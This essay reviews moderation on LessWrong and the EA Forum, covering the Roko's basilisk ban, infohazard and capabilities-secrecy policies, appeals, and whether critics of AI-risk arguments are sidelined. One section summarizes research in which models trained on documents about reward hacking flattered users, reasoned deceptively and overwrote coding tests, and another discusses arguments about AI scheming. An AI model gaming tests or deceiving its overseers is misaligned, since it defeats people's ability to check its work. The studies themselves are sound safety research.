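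The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces a furious comment in which Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. He said he was removing Roko's post because it would give people nightmares, and because thinking in enough detail about an AI that threatens people might give it a reason to carry out the threat. He doubted that anyone knew enough for the second danger to be real. He deleted the post and all its comments and banned the topic, and the ban lasted about five years.

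Most commenters had rejected the argument, pointing out that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had already done. The deletion removed these objections too. A few months later, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site that mocks fringe beliefs, wrote that LessWrong's members believed the danger was real. RationalWiki also mistook the argument for an attempt to raise money for Yudkowsky's work, although Roko had meant it as a criticism of Yudkowsky's plans. LessWrong's users couldn't correct either mistake on their own site. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article about the basilisk, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The moderation was the only evidence outsiders had for claiming that LessWrong took the idea seriously.

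One user protested the ban by threatening to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% each time someone censored a post or comment. Seven weeks later, Yudkowsky censored another post, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat. With about 7 billion people alive, that would have meant 7,000 expected deaths. The user lost about 100 karma in six hours.

Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never thought the argument was right, but was afraid that some variant of it might be. He saw no benefit to anyone from reading Roko's post, so even a small chance of harm seemed reason enough to delete it. He was also reluctant to explain why the argument failed, in case somebody used the explanation to repair it. In his view, experts on an infohazard shouldn't discuss it at all, even to say why a particular proposal doesn't work.

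A ban on an information hazard is very hard to challenge if it also forbids criticism of the banned argument. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and people can't find out whether an argument is true if nobody may explain what is wrong with it. Roko's argument was probably harmless, but the ban made it look like a secret that experts were afraid of.

Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argued that we hear only about the attempts that fail. The commenter said that a bot on one large Reddit forum deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The Roko affair is good evidence against loudly deleting something that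 many people have already read, but weak evidence about quiet removals.

LessWrong's ban is no longer in effect, though moderators may still delete especially poor discussions of the basilisk.

### What the written rules cover

The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* says moderators may delete or edit out "information hazards that concern us". It lists the phrase alongside spam and clickbait without defining it, and doesn't mention biology or AI capabilities.

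LessWrong's moderators say in the site's FAQ that they have no up-to-date statement of their overall policy. They decide case by case and try to publish their reasons. In "extremely extreme and exceedingly severe cases", they may decide that the site can't display something, and will probably move it back to the author's drafts, where other users can't read it. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, so it is no more private.

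The most detailed guidance on biology is *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020), which Ben Pace first wrote as a comment in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, after someone asked him to delete a post criticizing the CDC, the US public health agency. Pace said that people who work on biosecurity agreed on suppressing two kinds of information: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, even rough ones, and weaknesses that attackers are currently exploiting. If someone posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% of the world's population, he would move the post to their drafts, talk to them and introduce them to experts. He would remove it for good if they didn't seem to care about the danger. He couldn't stop them from posting it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks high in search results and he didn't want to help people find it.

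Pace refused to delete the criticism of the CDC. His critic feared that people would lose trust in the agency and ignore a later quarantine order, and Pace accepted that some people might die as a result. But he thought that readers needed to know when they could rely on official advice, and that institutions were most likely to reform during a crisis. He compared the case to GiveWell's early criticism of charities, which might have cost some of them money that would have saved lives, but helped donors find much better ones.

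Pace was less sure about advice on escaping quarantine. At first he said he would remove it, then added that people who give such advice often do so because they distrust the government, which makes it partly political criticism. The person who had asked for the deletion replied that Pace had misunderstood the complaint, which was mostly that the post contained factual errors and fell below LessWrong's standards. Moderators have ordinary ways to deal with a bad post, and calling it an infohazard makes a dispute about its accuracy look like a dispute about whether it could get people killed.

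Neither site's general rules give authors comparable guidance on AI capabilities. The closest is LessWrong's exception for AI agents that have important secrets, under which an agent should contact a moderator if it isn't sure whether publishing would do good or harm.

### Checking a draft in private

When each author decides alone what is safe to post, one misjudgment is enough to make a dangerous idea public. Suppose ten people independently discover the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious person decides for everyone. Authors can reduce the risk by asking others before they publish.

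Neither forum seems to have a formal system for this. In 2020 Pace said LessWrong's team had considered features that would let authors release sensitive work in stages. In practice, authors send drafts to people they trust. A member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team offered on the EA Forum to advise anyone with a possible infohazard. People could make contact anonymously through a form, but were asked to leave out the dangerous details and discuss them later by a safer method. Others have suggested a trusted expert whom newcomers could text, and a closed forum for people working on biological risks.

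Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in *Bioinfohazards* that an author can sometimes get nearly all the benefit of an idea by telling one key researcher. They also list the harms of secrecy, which can be as serious as those of sharing. For example, a weakness goes unfixed if nobody hears about it.

Even information that would come out eventually can be worth delaying. Suppose that once a method for making a pathogen is public, the risk of a global catastrophe is 0.25 percentage points a year, and that someone else would publish the method in ten years anyway. Over the next 30 years, the total risk is about 5% if the author keeps quiet and 7.5% if the author publishes now. The author has to weigh this difference against how much sooner other people could develop a defense if they knew about the method.

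Private checks work best for people with contacts. A newcomer may not know whom to ask, and experts have little reason to answer a stranger quickly. When a critic thinks a safety organization's research is dangerous, the people best able to judge may work there or be funded by the same donors.

### Research that might speed up AI

What alignment researchers learn about how AI systems work can also help people build more powerful ones. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep its new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Two years later it reported that its main line of secret research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to say why it failed or to avoid repeating it.

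A more detailed set of rules is in Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AI as capable as humans. Each project has one of three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about it.
- Private: certain groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety lab, but nobody may post about it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.
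- Public: anyone may know.

Conjecture's policy was that staff should make a new project secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Even a technique already in the literature can be sensitive, because people may pay it more attention if they learn that Conjecture uses it or is interested in it. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. The company was still recruiting these outsiders and named Yudkowsky among the people it was considering. Anyone, including senior leaders, who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job.

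Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely, but it shows why a company can't simply trust everybody.

A commenter from Lightcone warned that outside reviewers might take months, and that Leahy would find it hard to think about strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, since each of them has to agree. A third asked for a progress report in six months, but realized that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something.

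Secrecy also makes it harder to judge an organization. When Omega criticized Conjecture's published research, readers couldn't tell whether that work was typical or whether Conjecture was hiding much better results. Sharing the secret work with a few trusted people would help funders, but everyone else would have to take those people's word for it. Outsiders also can't check a claim that research is too dangerous to publish, because the evidence for it stays hidden.

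In 2023 the argument turned to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, supported this work but urged researchers to stop publishing it if they came to understand AI well enough to make it much more capable. Interpretability had already helped improve AI in a small way. Researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. The designers of H3, a new type of model, then used tasks based on this finding to work out what their design needed. It isn't clear how much longer they would have taken without it.

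In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether such findings help capabilities more than safety. They thought it depended on the work, and recommended publishing widely if the risk is low and otherwise showing the work to a few trusted people first. Thane Ruthenis proposed a stricter rule in the title of a December 2023 post, *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*. This rule would prevent the unilateralist's curse, but it would also let the most worried person in the field block a publication without convincing anyone.

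In practice, people have mostly chosen openness. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, so that outsiders could use it on other models. AI companies now probably have the most to hide, because they have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret whatever the forums' norms are.

### Posts that train the next AI

Some researchers now worry that forum posts could affect the behavior of AI models trained on them. The web text that AI companies use to train language models includes years of posts predicting that AI will deceive its makers and seize power. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such predictions might partly fulfill themselves if models learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

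Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by changing the test that checks a program. The researchers trained models on generated documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to do this, without showing how. Models trained on documents that described Claude as prone to cheating became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally overwrote the tests in coding tasks. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most serious behavior.

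In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about bad AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about good AI had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't erase them.

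Neither experiment measured the effect of real forum posts. The added documents were synthetic and dealt directly with how AI behaves, whereas LessWrong posts are a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. The models in the second experiment were also small by current standards. Still, the results suggest that companies could do more by adding good examples than forums could by removing bad ones.

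Authors who want to keep a post out of training data can include a canary string, a long random code that lets companies find and discard any document containing it. This works only if companies check for the string and people who copy the post also copy the code. In 2024 users found that a version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recite the canary string of BIG-bench, a well-known set of AI tests. The models may have learned it from pages that merely discussed it, but a search for the code should have caught those pages too.

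Forums could also block the programs that collect text for AI companies. Copying is fairly easy at present because the EA Forum's license allows reuse and LessWrong has an interface through which programs can download posts. But blocking could hinder alignment research, which increasingly uses AI, because a model that had never read about deceptive AI might be worse at recognizing it. Companies could instead train on this material separately, or label it so that a model learns about misbehavior without taking it as a description of itself.

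If authors responded by writing less about misaligned AI, it would mostly be those who take the danger seriously who held back, since people who argue that AI will probably behave well have no such reason to.

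## Can users see and contest moderators' decisions?

Moderators on both forums reject submissions, limit how often people may write, hide posts and ban users. To contest a decision, a user has to find out what the moderators did and why, and then reach someone who can change it.

### What each site publishes

LessWrong opened a public moderation log in June 2018, after Said Achmiz had asked for one. It lists deleted comments, bans imposed by authors, and users whom moderators have banned or limited. Since May 2023 it has also included rejected posts and comments, usually with an explanation. Ruby, who introduced this feature in *Rejected Content Section*, disliked filtering submissions out of sight and wanted readers to be able to find good ones that moderators had rejected by mistake. One reader asked the team to take down an especially offensive rejected comment, but a moderator thought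 that deciding which rejections to display wasn't worth the time.

The log is less informative about people who were already posting. In 2024, users under an automatic rate limit saw an explanation when they tried to comment, but users limited manually by a moderator did not. A moderator admitted the team probably should have built a way to show them one.

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka said he had started redesigning the log so that people could easily look up moderators' past comments and read an overview of how the team moderates. He seems to have delivered only part of this. By early 2026 the page gave criteria for rate limits, but the team doesn't seem to have announced a searchable history of decisions. In May 2026, Zack M. Davis had to query the site's data directly to find out how often moderators unlist posts, which leaves them readable only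 through a direct link.

The EA Forum collects its moderators' public comments on one page, including warnings, locked threads and bans. Ban notices usually give a reason and a length. For example, moderators banned one user for six months because they believed the user controlled four accounts that had voted and reacted on the user's own post. But if moderators rejected the post that led to a ban, readers can't see it, whereas LessWrong publishes most of what it rejects.

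### Decisions based on private votes

Some bans rest on voting records, which readers can't check. The best-documented case is from 2014, when the LessWrong user Jiro complained of being downvoted in bulk and asked Trike, the company that then maintained the site, to investigate. Trike's staff found that Eugine_Nier had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments. Kaj_Sotala, a volunteer moderator, asked the community what to do and had Trike check the downvotes on other users who had complained. Eugine_Nier was by far the biggest downvoter of six more people, and had given one of them 26 times as many downvotes as anyone else.

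LessWrong moderator Kaj_Sotala wrote to Eugine_Nier twice about mass downvoting other users. Eugine_Nier admitted to it and described it as weeding out users who weren't rational enough. On July 3, 2014, Kaj_Sotala announced a permanent ban and said that objections wouldn't change the decision.

The records were harder to interpret in other cases. Another user's ten biggest downvoters had given 150, 74, 55, 36, 32, 31, 28, 20, 19 and 17 downvotes, so the first gave about a third of the total. That person might have held a grudge or might just have seen a lot of comments they disliked, and Kaj_Sotala didn't feel able to reverse the votes. A third user, MugaSofer, had a balance of 1,625 downvotes from one person, who got a private warning and stayed anonymous because MugaSofer didn't want anyone banned and Kaj_Sotala knew of no other victims. The two punishments were very different, and readers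 knew about the warning only because Kaj_Sotala mentioned it in the comments.

Some users objected to the ban itself. Kaj_Sotala had become a moderator when someone gave the ten users with the highest karma the power to delete spam. He applied a harassment clause from a policy on deleting content, and the clause didn't mention votes. The ban stopped Eugine_Nier from posting, but he could still vote for the first three weeks. Several people, including one of the victims, would have preferred to stop him from voting and let him keep posting, because they thought some of his comments were good.

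LessWrong's moderators described such evidence more fully in a later warning. They reported that a user had downvoted about 40 of another person's posts and comments within an hour or two, typically eight seconds apart and in the order they appeared on the person's profile page. Readers still had to trust the figures but could judge whether they justified a warning.

The EA Forum limits who can see voting records. Moderators have to ask an engineer to look them up, which one moderator said happens at most once or twice a month. When several moderators had personal ties to a user who had apparently voted twice on the same item more than 200 times, those who decided the penalty saw only anonymized data. Users then disagreed about whether moderators should name people they ban for double voting. One thought the publicity could hurt a person much more than the ban. Moderators removed one name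 from an old announcement but left others, which users called inconsistent.

### Who hears an appeal?

Anyone can use an online form to appeal an EA Forum moderation decision, for themselves or someone else, anonymously if they wish. Moderators, the Forum's staff and some other people at CEA can read the appeals. According to the Forum's guide, someone outside the moderation team will review every appeal, but the version that lists the moderators as of August 2025 describes this process as still in preparation. The nonprofit social network Mastodon has a simpler safeguard. Under its policy, *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, moderators never review appeals against their own decisions.

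The EA Forum's most detailed published appeal concerned a user called dstudiocode, whom moderators had banned for a post that ended by asking whether murdering a meat eater should be considered ethical. Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda appealed the ban, and three people who had taken no part in it reviewed the decision. All three agreed that the Forum needed a rule against advocating serious harm. Two thought the post broke that rule but disagreed about whether it deserved a ban or only a warning. The third thought a philosophical question wasn't a call to action.

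The reviewers replaced the ban with a warning and a rate limit for the remaining three weeks. They kept some penalty partly because the user had repeatedly posted poor material and seemed to have lied about a second account. They apologized for the rushed ban notice and attributed most of the change to reasonable disagreement between moderators, so the original penalty had depended largely on which moderator decided it. The reviewers had examined the case this carefully because established users had made good points, and they said they couldn't do this for most newcomers. A user without well-known defenders would probably have served the ban.

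On LessWrong, a newcomer who disagrees with a rejection can message the team, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about it. The post may not help much, because the same moderators review newcomers' first submissions. People who object to other decisions can message the moderators or complain publicly on the site. Habryka promised to read these complaints and thought there was a decent chance he or a colleague would reply.

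A user who still disagrees cannot appeal to anyone above Habryka, but can try to get him removed by persuading Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure to replace Habryka as chief executive. Habryka admitted that the process for firing him wasn't as clear as he would like. Petitioning the board was unpromising in the Achmiz case because one of its members, Matthew Graves, had publicly defended the moderators.

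### One moderator or a panel?

Before banning Achmiz, Habryka considered recruiting impartial, independent judges with fixed terms, but decided against it. Good judges would need to have thought hard about moderation, and he would have to pay them well. He thought panel members tend to do a poor job because they have little stake in the result, whereas his salary and reputation depend on how well LessWrong does. He also thinks institutions use committees mainly to make decisions look defensible. He wanted users to be able to talk to the person responsible, who could change his mind during that conversation.

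He kept some features of a court. He will wait at least a few days before banning anyone with a long record, and will encourage Lightcone staff who disagree with him to publish their reasons. He said he would nearly always let the accused publish a defense on the site and would help people find it. He offered to attach to the announcement anything Achmiz sent within ten days.

In early September 2025, a question from a user called Sting tested the commitment to public disagreement. It asked which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka unlisted it and moved it into the comments under his own announcement. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement and expected a series of separate posts to take him another 100. He also thought that people who hadn't read the background would keep reopening the argument, and that moderators merged discussions fairly routinely.

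In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis reports searching for other cases in which moderators had unlisted an established user's personal blog post against the author's wishes, and finding none. Readers had given Sting's question 48 karma. Davis compares the move to moderators announcing the answer to a disputed probability puzzle, then turning every post with a different answer into a comment on their announcement. Habryka's worry about time was reasonable, since earlier threads about Achmiz had run to tens of thousands of words. But nobody had obliged him to answer every post, and he agreed when Davis pointed this out. A head moderator who hears all complaints has a reason to make them less visible. A panel would have less reason to do so because its members could share the work. Davis's critique stayed up as a separate post.

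Habryka's other safeguard is that people can leave. He asks those who do to say so publicly, so that he and others can see how much support the site has. Davis replies that people use a discussion site mainly because everyone else does, so anyone who leaves on their own loses the audience and changes nothing. Davis advises writers to treat LessWrong as they treat Twitter, as a site that is useful for reaching readers but has no special authority over how people should reason, and to keep the main copy of their work on their own blogs.

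A panel that heard only cases involving long-standing contributors would rarely meet. LessWrong's index of moderation posts includes only five that announce bans between 2014 and 2025, and three of those concern Eugine_Nier and the accounts he used to come back, though moderators also announce bans in comments. Limiting the panel's cases this way would answer much of Habryka's objection about cost, but not his point that its members would have little at stake.

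The EA Forum's system is a compromise between the two. Under *Some moderation team principles*, a moderator can warn a user without consulting the rest of the team but must consult them before a ban. LessWrong's moderators also discuss their bigger decisions with each other, but Habryka can overrule them.

### Case law or fixed rules?

In 2024 Habryka wrote that LessWrong has something like case law instead of laws, with moderators settling disputes one at a time and using the results as guidelines. He thinks clear rules invite people to go as far as the rules allow. Moderators also change their minds about what makes a good conversation, and he doesn't want old rules to hold them back. Raymond Arnold gave a related reason when he suspended Achmiz and Duncan Sabien in 2023. LessWrong's default rules were meant for people who mostly try to fit in and occasionally have a bad day, and he found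 it hard to write rules that would also work for people determined to change the site.

The argument about dstudiocode's post shows how hard it is to write a good rule. One user wanted a flat ban on hypothetical questions about murdering identifiable people or groups, because moderators would otherwise have to decide whose murder users could discuss. Another asked whether this would rule out debating the death penalty, and pointed out that dstudiocode could rewrite the post to be about executions. A third asked whether quoting the philosopher Peter Singer on killing infants would break the rule. The ban would be easy to apply, but it would prohibit some serious philosophy and allow a lightly edited version of the original post.

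Users complain that under case law they learn the rules only by breaking them. One user whom moderators limited in 2024 said that a moderator had first limited him under a newly invented rule and later banned him for three months. He had emailed the moderators to ask which comments were at fault, and said they gave him no examples. Habryka replied that the team had talked to him three times in the previous few months, and that most of the limited users were either fairly new or had heard from the team early on that their comments weren't good enough. Both accounts could be accurate, because moderators can repeatedly tell someone that their comments are poor without citing examples.

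Case law gives people fair warning because judges publish the facts and their reasons, so anyone can compare their own situation with past cases. The 2014 ban could have worked this way. One commenter suggested adding it to the written policy as a precedent, so that future users would know that votes were for judging comments and not the people who wrote them. Another warned that spelling out every possible abuse could give troublemakers ideas. LessWrong has published few rulings as full as those on Eugine_Nier and Achmiz, and it doesn't explain many smaller decisions, such as the manual limits. Davis complains that even the Achmiz ruling gives little guidance, since its test for prolific commenters is whether they provide value "by the lights of the moderators".

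Published rules can be wrong too, but users can catch the mistakes. One user found an automatic limit on the moderation page that was missing from Arnold's list. Users whom a moderator limits manually have no rule to look up.

### Do explanations help?

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 people whose posts Reddit's moderators had removed, and 37 percent didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to think about posting again. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who got explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. They estimated that explaining every removal would cut the odds of another removal by about a fifth. Moderators who explain removals may differ in other ways from those who don't,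 so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

An effect of that size would fit Habryka's experience that individual feedback rarely turns a poor commenter into a good one. Reddit's moderators also often remove posts for breaking specific rules, and a rule violation is easier to explain than a judgment that someone's reasoning is weak.

In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) followed two large Reddit forums for 13 months. Users who had seen moderators explain the removal of other people's posts went on to post more than similar users who hadn't. This is some evidence against the worry that visible moderation, such as a public log, frightens people away, at least when moderators give reasons.

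The 2019 study of posts also found that explanations from bots worked about as well as those written by moderators. LessWrong already sends standard messages to newcomers whose posts it rejects. It could do the same for users it limits by hand, which would take moderators little time.

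## Do the rules keep out critics of AI risk arguments?

Many people who build AI think that talk of human extinction is far-fetched, but few of them argue this on LessWrong. Some users blame the moderators. Said Achmiz's ban doesn't help settle whether they're right, because he was an insider who rarely wrote about AI. A forum can also lose critics for reasons its moderators don't control.

### Where critics drop out

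Take a machine learning researcher who reads one of Yudkowsky's essays and thinks it is wrong. The forums could lose this person in four ways:

1. The researcher never submits anything. No moderator has done anything, though the site's reputation may have played a part.
2. A moderator rejects the researcher's first post. This is moderation in the plainest sense.
3. Readers downvote the researcher, and the software then limits how often they can write. Readers cast the votes, but the LessWrong team wrote the formula that turns votes into limits.
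4. The researcher can post freely, finds the replies tiresome and stops. Moderators affect this only indirectly, through the design of the voting system and the conduct they accept from regulars.

The first group is probably the largest. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which skeptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn. In his account, the outsiders attack the belief as implausible in general, and insiders complain that nobody has answered their specific arguments.

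Even people who know the jargon sometimes keep quiet. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One researcher wrote a list of disagreements but didn't publish it. Yudkowsky asked why, and worried that people were waiting for somebody prominent to disagree first. Several users told him he was part of the reason. They said he had been calling other people's work on the problem useless, so people with doubts concluded they should keep quiet. One said that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing than people who agreed. Another commenter thought people mostly held back for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to learn more first, and that LessWrong was fairly good at showing it valued strong criticism.

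None of those researchers had broken a rule or dealt with a moderator. Looser rules wouldn't have brought their criticisms onto the site, though a change in Yudkowsky's tone might have made a difference.

### What the critics allege

The harshest accusations come from people whose activity LessWrong has limited. One wrote that the site can't make progress while newcomers face "a body of so-called knowledge that you're required to agree with". This person said regulars treat some subjects as settled and open their replies by claiming the critic hasn't read the site. Another said the voting system was designed to silence critics of Yudkowsky's views about the end of the world.

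A related complaint is about who decides that an objection has already been answered. LessWrong's moderators reject posts that ignore earlier discussion, and readers downvote them, but the people making these judgments mostly find the earlier answers convincing. One EA Forum user described an example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that all had to happen, and Nate Soares argued that this method makes the result too low. The user felt pressure to accept that Soares had settled the matter, but thought it more sensible to give his argument some weight and keep Carlsmith's estimate in mind too.

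The third complaint is that the forums punish views that are normal in machine learning. The user who reviewed the accounts limited in 2024 called Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, one of the site's best-informed writers on how AI systems work, and pointed to a "wall of downvotes" on Belrose's profile.

The EA Forum gets similar complaints. One newcomer had to wait five days between posts, mostly because of a single downvoted comment about the irony of debating rights for AI while people still lack basic rights. The newcomer then posted an argument that AI is already unsafe because its training data reflects human history. Readers downvoted it without comment, and the newcomer concluded that the Forum didn't welcome dissent.

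One commenter replied to this newcomer that every intellectual community takes some ideas for granted, considers others wrong but worth discussing, and ignores others. Biologists, for example, don't answer every creationist. A community is an echo chamber if it has too few ideas that it considers wrong but worth discussing, and ignoring somebody doesn't show that it is one. But someone whose idea is bad and someone whose idea is unfairly dismissed will feel much the same, so neither person's impression is good evidence.

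### What the moderators say

Habryka says he may enforce LessWrong's shared standards of reasoning but not his own opinions. He is comfortable limiting people for how they reach their conclusions.

Raymond Arnold's defense in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* is more about readers than moderators. He argues that readers heavily upvote good dissent and that taking the unpopular side hurts only weak posts. His two examples of successful dissent are Holden Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute and Paul Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky.

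A LessWrong moderator has said they try to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently than other posts, and asked users to report examples of bias. If moderators do this consistently, a skeptic's first post may have a slightly better chance of approval than an equally good one by someone who accepts the arguments for AI risk.

The difficulty with Habryka's defense is that people disagree about which methods are sound. Many machine learning researchers distrust long chains of argument that nobody has tested by experiment. A user once urged LessWrong to adopt this attitude, arguing that a belief reached through clever argument alone may be worthless. Yudkowsky's readers see refusing to consider such arguments as a mistake in reasoning, for reasons his founding essays explain. Habryka recommends those essays as the best guide to the site's standards. A moderator who judges only the method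 could therefore reject a typical skeptic in good faith.

### How well-known critics did

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's arguments seemed wrong and that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AI to its own specification and 100 leading experts checked the plan. He thought it had neglected a safer option, an AI that works like a map program, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user.

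The institute took Karnofsky's critique well. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and let Karnofsky quote his response that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. Muehlhauser later posted *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, thanking Karnofsky for the clarity and substance of his objections, and Yudkowsky also replied. One reader, who came to the site for its writing on psychology and had often heard the opposite view there, said the critique was very persuasive.

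But Karnofsky had prepared for a long time and posted only after many conversations with people on both sides. He had first assumed his doubts came from his own ignorance, and the institute's supporters had dismissed them as a layman's misunderstandings. He also ran a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the institute.

Christiano had even more standing. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, and he began *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with a list of agreements, the first of which was that AI has a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity. He said in the comments that he included them partly so nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. He put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at about 20%, and thought Yudkowsky was closer to certain. The post scored 887, 18 points less than the Yudkowsky post it answered. According to *Voting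 Results for the 2022 Review*, users voted it the third-best post of the year, behind two by Yudkowsky.

LessWrong users will reward someone who contradicts the site's founder, but Paul Christiano disagreed with him about how likely a disaster was, and most readers could accept Christiano's answer without giving up their reasons for reading the site.

Pope is a better test because he thinks the main arguments are mistaken. His 2023 reply to Yudkowsky's podcast interview scored 364, drew 233 comments, and was among the 20 highest-scoring posts of that year. It also outscored the copy of Yudkowsky's *Time* essay posted on the site. Pope knew the insiders' terminology and answered Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time.

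Pope and Belrose later set up their own website, AI Optimists, and published an essay there that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. A much more pessimistic writer replied on LessWrong in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and welcomed its substantive argument when so much of the debate had become personal.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a central argument for expecting AI to scheme, meaning to behave well in training so that it can seize power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any goal, because nearly every goal gives it a reason to behave for now, while an AI that values good behavior in itself must have a benign goal. There seem to be far more ways to be a schemer, so some people conclude that training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning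 would show that neural networks can't learn. Far more networks memorize their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet training usually finds one that succeeds on both.

Carlsmith, whose report the post criticized, replied on both forums that he was very excited to see people challenge arguments that had received far too little attention. The post scored 84 on the EA Forum. A draft of it also prompted Alex Turner, an established alignment researcher, to write *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which says that the field rests partly on confused ideas. Turner was worried because activists and researchers were asking for new laws in Washington, based partly on those ideas.

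The most prominent target of criticism in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) argued that the forecasting models behind it were badly built and fitted past data poorly. Eli Lifland, who had worked on those models, checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. The critique scored 286 on the EA Forum and 372 on LessWrong, where *AI 2027* itself scored 676. titotal writes under a pseudonym, so the score doesn't reflect an impressive job title, but LessWrong's readers already knew the name. In 2023 they had given 325 karma to titotal's experiment on whether extra pieces let a weaker chess player beat a computer.

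Even so, part of the discussion was about tone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, appreciated the substance of titotal's critique but wished the title had left out the word "bad". Another user objected to people who criticize the tone of the side they disagree with while appearing neutral. Someone who had worked on *AI 2027* replied that the scenario contained nothing as crude as calling its opponents' work bad. Many readers wouldn't notice the word in a post attacking an AI company.

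The other notable critique of 2025 barely reached LessWrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that they couldn't answer the AI safety community properly because it had no standard argument or agreed text. They argued, among other things, that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because engineers can adjust every part of a model and evolution can't do this with a brain. They published the critique on the website of their company, Mechanize, and had a commercial interest in its conclusion, since critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

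A reader copied the essay to the EA Forum, where one commenter replied that Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated the demand for empirical evidence in his founding essays. On LessWrong, McAleese called the essay a high-quality critique in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform* and noted that he hadn't seen anyone there share or discuss it. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, had posted on LessWrong for years, and in 2023 his correction of an error in one of Yudkowsky's books scored 377.

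Regulars sometimes bring in outside criticism themselves. The user who posted the opening of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong said they strongly disagreed with many parts of it but couldn't easily recall a better essay by an outsider, and urged readers to engage with it.

Overall, these cases support Arnold. Readers give high scores to well-argued dissent, and those scores can't come only from visiting skeptics, because a veteran's vote counts for more than a newcomer's. But every critic in these cases was well known, had learned the community's arguments in detail, or both. The cases provide very little evidence about competent but unknown writers whose posts are merely decent, and Arnold agrees that those writers do worse for disagreeing.

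Agreement with AI risk arguments is still much easier to find than criticism of them. Judging by their titles, none of LessWrong's 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025 argues that AI poses little danger, though at least three dispute claims of fast progress.

### A count that settles little

One person has tried to check whether LessWrong limits people for their views. After being limited in April 2024, this user went through about 15 other limited accounts and gave up the theory that opinions explained the limits. At least four of the account holders were very worried about AI, though the user still thought that some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI.

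This count is weak evidence for either side. The user had a grievance, knew who had been limited, and judged people's views by skimming. They also left out several people with negative total karma because the reason for limiting them seemed obvious, but these people may be the newcomers whom readers had voted down for disagreeing.

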